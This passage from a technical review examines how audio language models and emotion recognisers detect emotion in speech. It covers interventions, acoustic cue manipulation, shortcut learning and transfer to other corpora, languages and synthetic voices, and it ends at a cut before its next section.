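In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry CREMA-D clips labelled "angry" rather than "neutral" rose from 36.6% to 100% when α reached 2. All 18 combinations of model and task shifted in the expected direction. Replacing a clip's vector with one from a matched recording in the opposite emotion also moved the answer as predicted.

However, these changes did not improve the model's ability to tell anger from neutral speech. Adding the same vector to every clip works much like lowering the threshold for answering "angry", and Peng and Nuchged report that some clips of the opposite class also changed category. A related edit raised Phi-4's recall of anger on CREMA-D from 33% to 100%, although that model had lost much of the information about the emotion. An intervention can therefore produce the right answer even when the model barely detected the emotion. To show that an intervention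 has recovered hidden information, a tester must also report how many neutral clips the model now labels angry.

Switching off parts of a model gives more specific evidence. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for neurons that were unusually active for one emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. With their two best selection methods, switching off 0.5% of the neurons lowered accuracy on the matching emotion by 12 to 15 points. Average accuracy on the other emotions changed by less than two points, and switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Amplifying the selected neurons raised accuracy on their emotion by two to three points.

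These neurons clearly contribute to the models' answers, but they may respond to the words rather than the voice, because the words in the IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast recordings often express the emotion too. Zhao and colleagues also selected the neurons using only clips that the models had labelled correctly, so the neurons may reflect typical expressions of each emotion.

A failed intervention also needs a control. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio on recordings paired with a false written claim about the speaker. A probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly, but the model followed the claim. Copying later audio vectors back into earlier layers did not help. The same technique failed on the task other researchers had designed it for, helping on 14 of 300 items and hurting on 12, so Banerjee and colleagues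 drew no conclusion from the first failure about whether strengthening the audio works.

Blocking the influence of the claim worked better, but only in free-form answers, where it cut how often the model followed the claim from 100% to 38%. In the multiple-choice test, the model still followed the claim 98% of the time after the direct path from the claim to the answer was blocked. The two tests blocked different paths, so the answer format may not be the only reason for the difference.

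### Strong distress and subtle expression

At least three live systems can detect strong distress, fear and sarcasm, but they rarely act on them without a specific instruction. Their failures on the calls are therefore poor evidence that they cannot recognise those emotions.

Their correct answers also don't show that they have learned more than a stereotype. When the researchers had the synthesiser produce audible crying, all five listeners heard the distress. A model that had only learned that crying means distress would pass that test and still miss a distressed person who speaks in a flat voice. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, models did no better than chance on the mildly frustrated excerpts, although people could often hear the frustration.

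Mangla's calls include quieter states, such as confusion and resignation, as well as acute alarm. When the four leading systems had identified the caller's state, they followed the words in 6% of the alarm cases and 52% of the quieter ones. The gap was smaller for volunteers, who followed the words in 7% and 26% of the calls they answered, so some quiet calls may have a less obvious correct action. Mangla also chose this grouping after seeing the results. The expression was seldom subtle even in the quiet calls, because the synthesiser was instructed to express the state strongly in 36 of the 45.

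Probes can miss the same problem. In Peng and Nuchged's study, some of the features that most influenced the answers correlated with loudness, at 0.51 to 0.73 on CREMA-D for two models. A probe that learned "loud means angry" would do well on such recordings, and a researcher might conclude that the model represents anger.

A better test would use clips of anger spoken in a level voice that listeners still recognise as anger, along with neutral clips matched for speaker, words and loudness. The tester would first train a probe on typical anger and try it on these clips. If the probe succeeds but the model answers "neutral", the model is probably not using the evidence of anger in its vectors. If the probe fails, the tester can train a second one on level-voiced anger from different speakers. If that probe succeeds, the vectors contain evidence of level-voiced anger but represent it differently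 from typical anger, as the stereotype explanation predicts. If it also fails despite having enough examples, the encoder may have discarded the evidence.

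## Changing one acoustic cue at a time

Recordings of anger in a level voice may be hard to collect. Testers can check for a stereotype more directly by changing one acoustic cue in an ordinary clip by a known amount and comparing how much the model's answer and listeners' answers change. If making a calm voice louder changes the model's answer to "angry" while listeners still hear calm, the model gives loudness more weight than they do.

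### The procedure, with a worked example

The tester makes two copies of each clip with the same software, one with the cue changed and one with the change set to zero. The second copy matters because the software itself leaves traces in the audio. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) scaled the pitch and speed of Japanese speech by nine factors from 0.5 to 2. At a factor of 1, the software makes no intended change, so a lower rating reflects damage from the processing.

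Listeners then name the emotion in both copies without knowing which is which, and the model does the same. If m is the model's probability for an emotion and h is the share of listeners who hear it, then

$$\text{excess shift} = (m_{\text{changed}} - m_{\text{copy}}) - (h_{\text{changed}} - h_{\text{copy}})$$

In this invented example, a speaker reads a sentence calmly and the tester raises the volume by 10 decibels, which multiplies the height of the wave by $10^{10/20}$, or about 3.2:

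| | Unchanged copy | 10 dB louder | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of anger | 0.10 | 0.75 | +0.65 |
| Share of 20 listeners who hear anger | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |

The excess shift is 0.60. The model's answer changes from "calm" to "angry", although the pitch, rhythm and voice quality are still a calm speaker's and 18 of the 20 listeners hear no anger. The result from one clip could be a fluke, so the tester should repeat this with many speakers and also lower the volume of angry clips.

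A ten-decibel change in loudness is realistic. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) found that the angry clips in CREMA-D are on average 10.5 decibels louder than the neutral ones.

A 10-decibel increase cuts off the peaks of the original wave if they are higher than about a third of the maximum, and the resulting distortion may itself sound like shouting. Turning both copies down first avoids this. Listeners must also keep their own volume fixed. Some models rescale every clip to a standard volume, so the increase cannot change their answers, whatever they have learned.

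The listeners need checking too. In the frustration experiment in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, the ten raters heard the excerpts in five different orders. The excerpts were mixed with six RAVDESS clips that tested the raters' attention, and all ten raters passed.

### What each manipulation removes

| Manipulation | What it removes or changes | What remains | Likely side effect |
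|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise loudness | Differences in volume between clips | Pitch, timing, voice quality, words | Louder background noise in quiet clips |
| Shift pitch | Average pitch | Melody, timing, words | The speaker seems older, younger or artificial |
| Flatten pitch | Melody | Timing, words | A robotic voice |
| Stretch time | Speaking rate and length of pauses | Melody, words | Smeared consonants |
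| Low-pass filter | Most of the detail that identifies words | Melody, rhythm, changes in loudness | Loss of voice quality |
| Move prosody to another voice | The original speaker's identity | Words, melody, timing | Traces of the synthesiser |

Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025), in *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, used two of these manipulations on a task unrelated to emotion. Their model received a spoken question and had to mark the stretch of a spoken passage that answered it. One version of the recordings had pitch and loudness flattened to each utterance's average. The other kept only frequencies below 300 Hz, which removes most of what distinguishes one word from another. The researchers trained a model on each version and tested it on all of them. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure the overlap between the marked stretch and the correct one:

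| Training speech | Tested on natural | Tested on flattened | Tested on filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 33.3 | 26.1 | 10.0 |
| Flattened | 26.7 | 32.4 | 8.9 |
| Filtered | 8.3 | 7.0 | 18.5 |

The model trained on natural speech lost seven points on flattened speech, but a model trained on flattened speech scored 32.4, so the flattened recordings still contained nearly everything the task required. Much of the seven-point loss probably came from the unfamiliar sound rather than from missing prosody. Flattening the loudness, for example, makes breaths very loud. An emotion model could fail on altered clips for the same reason. Training a second model on the altered clips would show how much evidence of emotion they still contain.

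On the filtered recordings, the models still scored well above the 6.0 they reached on white noise. Chi and colleagues attribute this to prosody, but some words probably survived the filtering. A speech recogniser trained on filtered speech still got many words right at the 300 Hz cut-off, with a word error rate of 57.5%. When the researchers paired questions with random passages, the score on a hand-checked set of filtered recordings fell from 18.3 to 9.8. Melody and rhythm give little information about which passage answers a question, so leftover words are a likely reason for the drop.

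A 300 Hz low-pass filter also removes most evidence of voice quality from emotional speech. It may even weaken the intonation it is meant to keep, because a shouting speaker's pitch can rise above 300 Hz.

Resynthesis can preserve much more detail. *Preserving Prosody in Speaker Anonymization* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds speech in another voice with the original prosody. Listeners heard word sequences that can be grouped in different ways, such as "the market is at thirty one twenty seventh avenue", and matched them to the intended reading 94.3% of the time. The transfer therefore preserves phrasing, but it might not preserve emotion. A tester could give a calm speaker's voice the prosody of angry speech, confirm with listeners that the result sounds angry, and check whether the model also labels it angry.

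### How sensitive models are

Most published measurements cover only part of this procedure. Peng and Nuchged, for example, equalised loudness but did not test listeners. In CREMA-D, a randomly chosen angry clip is louder than a randomly chosen sad one 98% of the time, so a model could tell these emotions apart by volume alone. In VESUS, the angry clip is louder 74% of the time. Peng and Nuchged set all clips to the same average level and trained new probes on the vectors of five audio language models. Probe accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points with the new probes and 3.0 with the original ones.

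Overall volume therefore explains little of the emotional information in those vectors, though some models may have normalised the volume anyway. Equalising volume also leaves pitch, voice quality and changes in loudness within a clip intact. To remove these cues, Peng and Nuchged predicted the probes' inputs from 20 acoustic measurements and kept only what the measurements could not predict. On CREMA-D, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 75.2% for Qwen2-Audio and from 66.8% to 34.7% for Phi-4-multimodal, where chance is 25%. Most of what the probe found in Phi-4 overlapped with simple acoustic properties. Acoustic stereotypes would produce this overlap, but people also express emotion through those properties, so the calculation removes legitimate evidence too.

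A model whose answer never moves may be unable to detect the cue. For *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, researchers made two versions of each recording, with one cue set very low in one and very high in the other, and asked which was higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| | Pitch | Loudness | Spectral tilt | Pitch variation | Loudness variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three listeners | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
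| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 96% | 93% | 87% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 83% | 95% | 91% | 51% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60% | 52% | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| gpt-realtime | 57% | 54% | 56% | 52% | 42% |

The changes were far larger than those in natural speech, yet the last two models did little better than chance. If gpt-realtime assigned the same emotion to a loud and a quiet copy, that would be weak evidence that it had learned to ignore loudness, because it may not detect the difference. Asking a model which copy is louder is therefore a useful first step, although its emotion labels might still change with a difference that it cannot report.

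Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, come closest to comparing a model's use of cues with people's, though for sarcasm. They had a synthesiser speak 24 neutral sentences in all eight combinations of loud or soft, fast or slow, and varied or flat pitch. Sixty-six listeners and Qwen3-Omni rated the sarcasm from 1 to 5. Each change had this estimated effect on the rating:

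| Change | Listeners | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Soft to loud | +0.29 | +0.04 |
| Fast to slow | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Varied to flat pitch | +0.14 | +0.13 |

Listeners responded mainly to loudness and the model mainly to speaking rate. The researchers tested whether each effect differed from zero, but not whether the model's effects differed from the listeners'. The prompt told the model to consider speaking rate, which may have increased that cue's effect. Still, the design suits emotion well, because testing cues only one at a time would miss a model that ignores loudness alone but answers "angry" when a voice is loud, fast and high.

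A cue that matters to people can also have little effect on a model's scores. Takagi and colleagues tested six models that predict the naturalness of speech. When most phrases had the wrong Japanese pitch accent, listeners' average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.16, but no model's score changed by more than 0.1. Five of the six models gave lower-pitched speakers higher scores, but listeners did not. None of the models had been trained on Japanese speech, which may explain some of the difference.

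Changing only the prompt takes less work. *Acoustic Cue Alignment in Audio Language Models for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller, 2026) added short written summaries of properties such as energy and pitch, then altered the summaries without changing the audio. The models' predictions shifted but did not collapse, so they apparently still depended partly on the recording. This method measures the influence of a written description, which may differ from the influence of the sound itself.

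### Important features are not always the ones a model uses

Hearing aids constantly alter loudness and other cues. *Preservation Of The Emotional Attributes of Speech* is a project by the Swiss research institute Idiap and the hearing-aid company Sonova to find out which kinds of processing damage emotional cues. In *Towards Interpretable Emotion Recognition*, a related study that Sonova partly funded, Kaloga and Kodrasi (2025) ranked 6,373 acoustic features by their importance to four kinds of classifier on six corpora. The top 6% were enough to match the full set's performance on every corpus. Pitch and a measure close to perceived loudness were among the most important properties.

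Kaloga and Kodrasi measured which features help a classifier but did not alter any recordings, leaving the effects of sound processing for later. The ranking also depends heavily on the corpus. The six lists contain 2,282 entries but 1,687 different features, so at least 1,092 features appear in the list for only one corpus.

A feature may be strongly associated with the label but have little influence on a model. In the recordings used for *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, loudness had one of the strongest associations with pain. But when the researchers altered cues by about one standard deviation, their pain classifier responded more to the balance of high and low frequencies and to the length of pauses than to loudness. Altering the speaking rate also changed its output, but the researchers attribute this effect to resynthesis artefacts.

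Their measurements also show that changing only one cue is hard. Raising the volume by 1 decibel changed the loudness measure by 0.71 standard deviations and a measure of how quickly the spectrum changes by 1.23. A tester should therefore measure the altered clips again and report every measure that changed.

### When the cue is real evidence

A model isn't necessarily wrong to change its answer when a clip's loudness changes, because loudness can differ between emotions. Among CREMA-D clips that a model classified correctly, *Beyond saliency* (2025) reports an average loudness of 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness) for anger and 0.19 for sadness.

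The invented corpus in which 90% of angry clips and 10% of the others are loud shows how much loudness can reasonably shift a prediction. Suppose the other cues in a clip together put the odds of anger at 1 to 20. If the clip is quiet, the odds fall ninefold to 1 to 180, a probability of 0.6%. If it is loud, they rise ninefold to 9 to 20, a probability of 31%. A model that made this shift would be using the statistics of its corpus correctly, but the correct shift would be zero on recordings where loudness depends only on the distance to the microphone.

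Changing an acoustic cue can also change the emotion listeners hear. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) reports that lowering the pitch changed the arousal people heard in 10% of cases and the valence in 29%. Background noise rarely changed perceived arousal or valence. According to *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (2021), raising the pitch or speed usually made speech sound more aroused. A tester who kept the original labels for pitch-shifted clips would therefore count some correct responses as errors.

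Shortening clips raises the same problem. In *Empirical Interpretation of the Relationship Between Speech Acoustic Context and Emotion Recognition*, Ollerenshaw, Jalal and colleagues (2023) removed 100 frames from the end of eNTERFACE clips, and their model's score fell from 93.3% to 82.2%. Without listeners' judgments of the shortened clips, it is unclear whether the model became less reliable or the clips conveyed less emotion.

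Turning up a recording's volume is also different from speaking more forcefully. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025) reports that shouted speech has a higher pitch and a different spectral slope as well as greater intensity. A model whose predictions do not change when the volume rises by 10 decibels could therefore still label every raised voice as angry. Testing for this requires recordings of people shouting without anger, for example across a room, and listeners who confirm that the recordings do not sound angry.

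### Finding shortcuts without guessing them first

All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue. In September 2026, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, described a method that looks for suspicious sounds automatically. It works in four steps:

1. Divide a clip into 100-millisecond segments, silence different combinations of them, and record how the classifier's output changes. A second model uses these results to estimate how much each segment matters.
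2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio language models describe what remains in 30 clips of each class.
4. Have a language model extract up to five recurring sounds from each model's descriptions, and keep those on which at least three of the six agree.

The researchers tested this on everyday sounds by planting five shortcuts. In one training set, for instance, every clip of applause also contained laughter. They checked whether each classifier had learned its shortcut by testing it on target clips with and without the extra sound. The scores are the average of recall on the target class and recall on everything else:

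| Target and planted sound | With planted sound | Without it | What the method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | No clock |

The classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts. The method identified three of these clearly and the wind sound only vaguely. It did not report the clock sound, which the classifier had not learned to use, and it reported no planted sounds for classifiers trained without them.

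Bolaños and colleagues therefore report no false alarms, but the method also produced "Explosion" and "Beep" for an applause classifier trained on clips without laughter. They attribute "Explosion" to misheard applause and "Beep" to music that sounded like a beep after the cutting. Someone still has to listen to the clips and decide which findings are real.

In emotion recognition, the method could reveal a click, a breath or a laugh that the classifier depends on. It is less suited to acoustic stereotypes, because loudness and pitch are present throughout a clip and may not make any one moment stand out. The audio language models might also describe a loud segment as "an angry voice", which would hide the shortcut by naming the emotion instead of the loudness. When the method does find a suspicious sound, the tester can remove it from some clips, add it to others, and compare the model's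 answers with listeners' again.

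## Testing on other corpora, languages and synthetic voices

An out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, can also expose shortcuts that nobody suspected, because accidental correlations often disappear in another corpus. For example, the actors in one studio may have leaned towards the microphone whenever they played anger, while angry podcast guests probably didn't. However, a new corpus also differs in many other ways, so a lower score can have several causes.

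### Changing one thing at a time

A new corpus usually brings new speakers, recording conditions, label definitions and class frequencies, and sometimes a new language. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested transfer between four English corpora that have from four to eight emotions and range from studio acting to podcasts. Some of the labels are intended emotions and others perceived ones. To find out which change lowers a score, the tester has to make each one separately:

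| What changes | What stays the same | How to arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Corpus, sentences, microphone | Hold out speakers within the corpus |
| Recording conditions | The performances | Play the test clips down a telephone line or in an echoing room and record them again |
| Language | Speakers, microphone, label definition | Record bilingual speakers |
| Label definition | The clips and the model's answers | Score the same answers against two sets of labels |
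| Class frequencies | The sound and label of each clip | Draw test sets with different proportions of each emotion |

CREMA-D suits the label comparison because it has labels for both intended and perceived emotions. A tester can also vary the rule that turns listeners' votes into labels, as *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* does for models trained on MSP-Podcast and tested on the IMPROV corpus. With a threshold of one quarter of the votes, for instance, a clip can have two correct labels.

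Class frequencies matter because a model learns how common each emotion is. If the frequencies in both corpora are known, the tester can correct the model's output z for each emotion i, using its share p of the training data and its share q of the test data:

$$z_i' = z_i + \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose half of the training clips were neutral and a tenth were angry, but each emotion makes up a quarter of the test clips. A model that gives a clip a probability of 0.5 for neutral and 0.3 for anger favours neutral by 5 to 3. Correcting for the change in proportions makes it favour anger by 3 to 1, even though the recording and what the model has learned about how anger sounds are unchanged.

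### From one corpus to another

Two benchmarks from 2024 showed how large the problem is. *SER Evals* (Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem, 2024) trained small classifiers on the outputs of nine encoders, using 19 corpora in 13 languages. It corrected for class frequencies and tested transfer only between corpora whose emotions matched. Whisper Large v2 was the best encoder on familiar corpora, with an average macro-F1 of 0.78 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but it averaged 0.19 on unfamiliar ones. Guessing among six or seven equally common emotions would score about 0.14 to 0.17.

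However, the first average covers all 19 corpora and the second covers only the nine with matching emotions, so part of the difference may come from harder corpora. Most of the transfers also changed the language, the speakers and the recording conditions at the same time.

*EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer between four English corpora: IEMOCAP, RAVDESS, SAVEE and MELD, which contains dialogue from *Friends*. Each corpus supplied 240 test clips, divided equally between four emotions. Averaged over the 12 pairs of training and test corpora, a classifier built on Whisper was right 47% of the time and one built on the smallest wav2vec 2.0 model 28%, compared with 25% for guessing. The Whisper classifier did best between RAVDESS and SAVEE, which both contain clean recordings of actors, scoring 67% in one direction and 50% in the other.

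These low scores are poor evidence of acoustic stereotypes, because the test clips were probably quite typical. To remove labelling errors, Ma, Chen and colleagues kept a clip only if another model, emotion2vec, predicted the labelled emotion. That rule also removes clips of quiet anger if emotion2vec misclassifies them. The classifiers therefore misclassified many clips that emotion2vec had classified correctly.

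The newer results from Zhang and colleagues show why the choice of comparison matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on each of four corpora and tested it on all four. The scores are macro-F1 from 0 to 100:

| Trained on | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
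| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

The model trained on CREMA-D drops from 91.1 on its own corpus to 25.8 on podcasts, which looks like a collapse. But the model trained on podcasts scores only 29.2 there. The podcast clips are hard for both models, and training on the wrong corpus costs just 3.4 points. With S for the score, A for the training corpus and B for the new one, the useful comparison is

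$$\text{transfer loss} = S_{B \to B} - S_{A \to B}$$

The average transfer loss across the 12 pairs is 6.4 points. Training on MELD even gives a better result on podcasts than training on podcasts. The acted corpora also have fewer emotion labels than MSP-Podcast, which raises their scores for reasons unrelated to sound.

The losses may be small partly because the model had already been trained on some of these corpora. Zhang and colleagues note that Qwen2-Audio's training data are undisclosed and that the other model they tested, Audio Flamingo 3, was trained on data that include IEMOCAP and MELD. Fine-tuning on other corpora also helped Audio Flamingo 3 much less, beating its best result without fine-tuning for only three of the 12 pairs.

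Some cross-corpus studies deliberately use part of the new corpus. *M4SER* (2025) sets aside 30% of it for tuning, so its scores measure transfer aided by some data from that corpus.

### Other languages

The cleanest comparison of languages uses two very similar podcast corpora, both of spontaneous speech that listeners rated under the same protocol. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) trained WavLM on either about 100 hours of English from MSP-Podcast or 100 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin from BIIC-Podcast. On Mandarin development data, the English-trained model's correlations with the ratings were mostly about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than the Mandarin-trained model's. The listeners' culture differed along with the language, so differences in how they rated emotion may explain part of this small loss.

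Arousal transferred most easily. After ten hours of extra training on Mandarin, the English model's predictions had a correlation of 0.624 with arousal ratings on the test set, slightly above the 0.606 of the model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin alone. For valence, it needed 20 hours to roughly match the Mandarin-trained model, at 0.362 against 0.365. This fits the idea that models learn vocal energy first and most robustly. But valence was also harder for the Mandarin-trained model, so a low valence score in a new language isn't enough to show that a model has learned a rule that works only in the old one.

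People can provide another reference. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* tested models and listeners on German and Chinese recordings of four emotions:

| | German recordings | Chinese recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on German | 98.9% | 52.2% |
| German listeners | 91.7% | 82.6% |
| Model trained on Chinese | 62.8% | 91.4% |
| Chinese listeners | 73.3% | 79.5% |

The German model lost 47 points on Chinese, while German listeners lost nine. The model also confused anger with happiness more often than people did, as a model that relies on arousal would. A classifier trained on the German encoder's vectors for Chinese clips reached 84.2%, so the encoder did capture cues to emotion in the Chinese recordings.

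Language may not be the main cause, though, because all the German recordings come from one actor. The German model learned how one man sounds angry, and its 98.9% score was measured on his voice too. Testing it on a second German speaker would have helped separate the effect of language from that of the speaker, since a score near 52% would mean that language had little effect. The Chinese recordings come from the ESD corpus, which has ten Mandarin and ten English speakers, according to *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026). Training on one of its languages and testing on the other would keep the corpus the same, although the speakers would still differ.

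Borre and colleagues kept the speakers fixed too, and their model's errors did not differ significantly between Danish and English. With only 24 speakers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants may also have expressed anger in a Danish way in both languages, in which case the words changed but the expression stayed much the same.

### Human recordings and their synthetic versions

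The worst failure on new data comes from synthetic speech. In July 2026, Ge, Zhao and colleagues reported in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* that emotion2vec, a speech encoder pretrained for emotion, did well on human recordings but badly on synthetic ones. They examined four explanations for the difference.

Because the synthetic voices might not have expressed the emotions clearly, four graduate students from the research group listened to the clips and discarded those that did not convey the intended emotion well. Accuracy on the remaining clips was still poor. The listeners saw the intended emotion and answered yes or no, which is easier than naming an emotion without a hint, so a clip halfway between fear and surprise could pass as either.

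Another possible explanation was that the model had too little training data for disgust, fear and surprise. This fitted its errors on one synthesiser's speech, but on speech from the others it also failed on anger, happiness and sadness, for which it had plenty of examples.

The sentences might also have been unfamiliar to the model, since GPT-4o had written them. When Ge and colleagues had the synthesisers speak transcripts of the human recordings in TESS instead, the model still failed.

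That left a difference between human and synthetic speech itself. The researchers trained emotion2vec on human recordings or on synthetic versions of them, and tested each model on both. They also tested C2SER, an open emotion recogniser built on a language model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training:

| System | Human IEMOCAP | Synthetic IEMOCAP | Human TESS | Synthetic TESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
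| emotion2vec, trained on human speech | 71.28% | 49.58% | 99.64% | 15.31% |
| emotion2vec, trained on synthetic speech | 55.67% | 89.20% | 15.00% | 91.84% |
| C2SER | 78.64% | 74.24% | 47.50% | 54.59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.10% | 72.02% | 22.14% | 26.53% |

On synthetic TESS, the model trained on human speech did no better than guessing among seven emotions. The results for each emotion imply that it was right on 30 of 196 clips (18 angry, 11 fearful and one surprised). It recognised none of the happy, sad, neutral or disgusted clips. The model trained on synthetic speech recognised every neutral human clip in TESS but almost nothing else.

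The collapse did not occur in every test. On IEMOCAP, the human-trained model lost only 22 points, and it recognised synthetic happiness more often than human happiness (80% against 64%). Gemini scored higher on the synthetic versions of both corpora than on the originals, and C2SER did so on TESS, although Ge and colleagues write that the more advanced systems still show a significant gap.

Gemini's advantage may have causes other than a better understanding of synthetic voices. About half of the synthetic IEMOCAP clips were neutral, compared with a third of the human ones, which helps a system that often answers "neutral". The listeners had also removed unclear clips from the synthetic set only. In IEMOCAP, the words can also reveal the emotion, whether the voice is human or synthetic.

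### Did the speakers overlap?

The score of 99.64% on human TESS probably depends on the model having heard the same voices in training. According to PaddlePaddle's *TESS* page, the corpus has two actresses, aged 26 and 64, who each recorded 200 words in the phrase "Say the word …". Ge and colleagues do not say how they split the corpus, but their percentages fit a test set of 280 clips, a tenth of the total. Holding out one actress would have given 1,400 test clips, unless they used only some of her recordings, so both women were probably in the training data. The same model scored 77.88% on RAVDESS, where the numbers fit a test set of two held-out actors.

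Other models do equally well on TESS when the test speakers also appear in the training data. Ma, Chen and colleagues put the same speakers in both sets because the corpus has so few, and one encoder reached 99.86%. The drop from 99.64% to 15.31% may therefore reflect both a change of speaker and the change from human to synthetic speech.

The earlier tests on human speech may have a similar problem. According to the *emotion2vec+* model card, researchers fine-tuned the model's first version on the EmoBox collection, which includes TESS and CREMA-D. Ge and colleagues do not specify which version they used for those tests.

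### Where the synthesiser changes the result

Another experiment by Ge and colleagues comes closer to changing one thing at a time. The synthesiser works in three steps. A language model turns text into tokens, which are codes for short stretches of speech. A second network turns the tokens into a spectrogram, using a reference recording for the voice, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. The researchers ran TESS recordings through the later steps alone and then through the whole process, using the original recording as the reference:

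| Speech given to emotion2vec | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | 83.93% |
| Rebuilt from their spectrograms | 82.43% |
| Rebuilt from their own tokens | 84.07% |
| Generated from text | 34.57% |
| Generated from text, unclear expressions removed | about 50% |

Almost all the loss came from generating the tokens, and much less came from changing the voice. When the researchers used reference recordings of other people, including a RAVDESS actor, the second step still caused only slightly more error on average than the vocoder. A new speaker is therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss in this experiment.

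Removing unclear clips recovered about 15 of the 50 points lost, so weak expression caused part of the loss. The rest probably comes from how the synthesiser renders the emotion, because the tokens it generates from text help determine the rhythm and melody of the speech.

Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers on emotion2vec's vectors. The classifiers distinguished synthetic from human speech with 99.81% accuracy but identified the emotion with only 59.86%. The researchers infer that traces of synthesis interfere with emotion recognition. But the two figures have different baselines, since guessing gives 50% for the first task and about 14% to 17% for the second. The rebuilt recordings also presumably carried traces of the vocoder, yet emotion2vec recognised their emotions about as well as before, so such traces don't necessarily affect emotion recognition much.

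### Shortcut or unfamiliar input?

Ge and colleagues conclude that emotion recognisers often exploit "non-robust shortcuts". In the strict sense, a shortcut relies on an incidental property that accompanied an emotion in the training data, so a model trained only on human speech cannot have learned the presence of synthesis as a shortcut. A model can also fail because of domain shift, when new inputs are unlike anything in its training data. Even a model with a much better rule than "loud means angry" may fail on a bad telephone line because it has never encountered such sound.

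These causes should leave different traces:

| Check | Shortcut | Unfamiliar input | Different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at which clips fail | Clips where the cue and the emotion no longer go together | Clips of all kinds, often with one or two answers for everything | Clips near the border between two emotions |
| Return to the training corpus | The model also fails on its rare exceptions, such as quiet anger | Familiar clips fail after the same change in sound | Familiar clips fail when scored by the new definition |
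| Train on some of the new corpus | Exceptions to the old correlation help most | Typical clips help too | Clips with the new labels help |
| Ask new listeners | They hear the labelled emotion | They hear the labelled emotion | They agree with the model when they use the old definition |

Testing on another corpus gives stronger evidence of a shortcut when a correlation is known to differ between the corpora. Ge and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio averaged 73.3% on two corpora where the words usually reveal the emotion, but 19.6% on TESS and CREMA-D, where they do not. The corpora differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with the conflict tests in which audio language models followed the words.

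The evidence for emotion2vec is mixed. The few answers it got right on synthetic TESS were nearly all "angry" or "fearful", which suggests that the input was unfamiliar. The listeners' instructions also described typical cues, such as high energy for anger and a slower pace for sadness, so the clips they passed should often have been typical expressions, on which a model with an acoustic stereotype ought to do well. But the loss in accuracy arose at the stage where the synthesiser generates the delivery of the sentence, and a stereotype could fail if that delivery differs from human acting in ways that listeners accept.

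The researchers' best evidence for a shortcut comes from a classifier trained on both human and synthetic speech. It scored 78.43% on human CREMA-D and over 88% on synthetic versions of IEMOCAP and TESS, but 32.77% on synthetic versions of CREMA-D from the same two synthesisers. Its training data included both the synthesisers and the sentences, but not in that combination. The model may have learned separate rules for each corpus, such as relying on the words in IEMOCAP. Training it to ignore whether speech was synthetic raised the score on synthetic CREMA-D to between 41% and 51%, although Ge and colleagues report no improvement in generalisation. Scores on other synthesisers barely rose.

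The same uncertainty applies to the synthetic clips in EmoNet-Voice. A model trained on human speech might fail to recognize contentment in them only because its training data had no examples of how contentment sounds in GPT-4o's generated speech.

The synthetic clips from Ge and colleagues are public, as *Synthesis_SER*, so other researchers could use them to test directly for a stereotype. New listeners would first name the emotion in each clip without seeing the intended one. The researchers would then take the angry clips that listeners recognised equally well, measure their pitch, loudness and timing, and separate those that resemble human anger in the training data from those that do not. A model with an acoustic stereotype of anger would recognise the first group and miss the second. If a model missed both groups, unfamiliar input would be the better explanation.

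## Why training favours typical cues, and what has been tried against it

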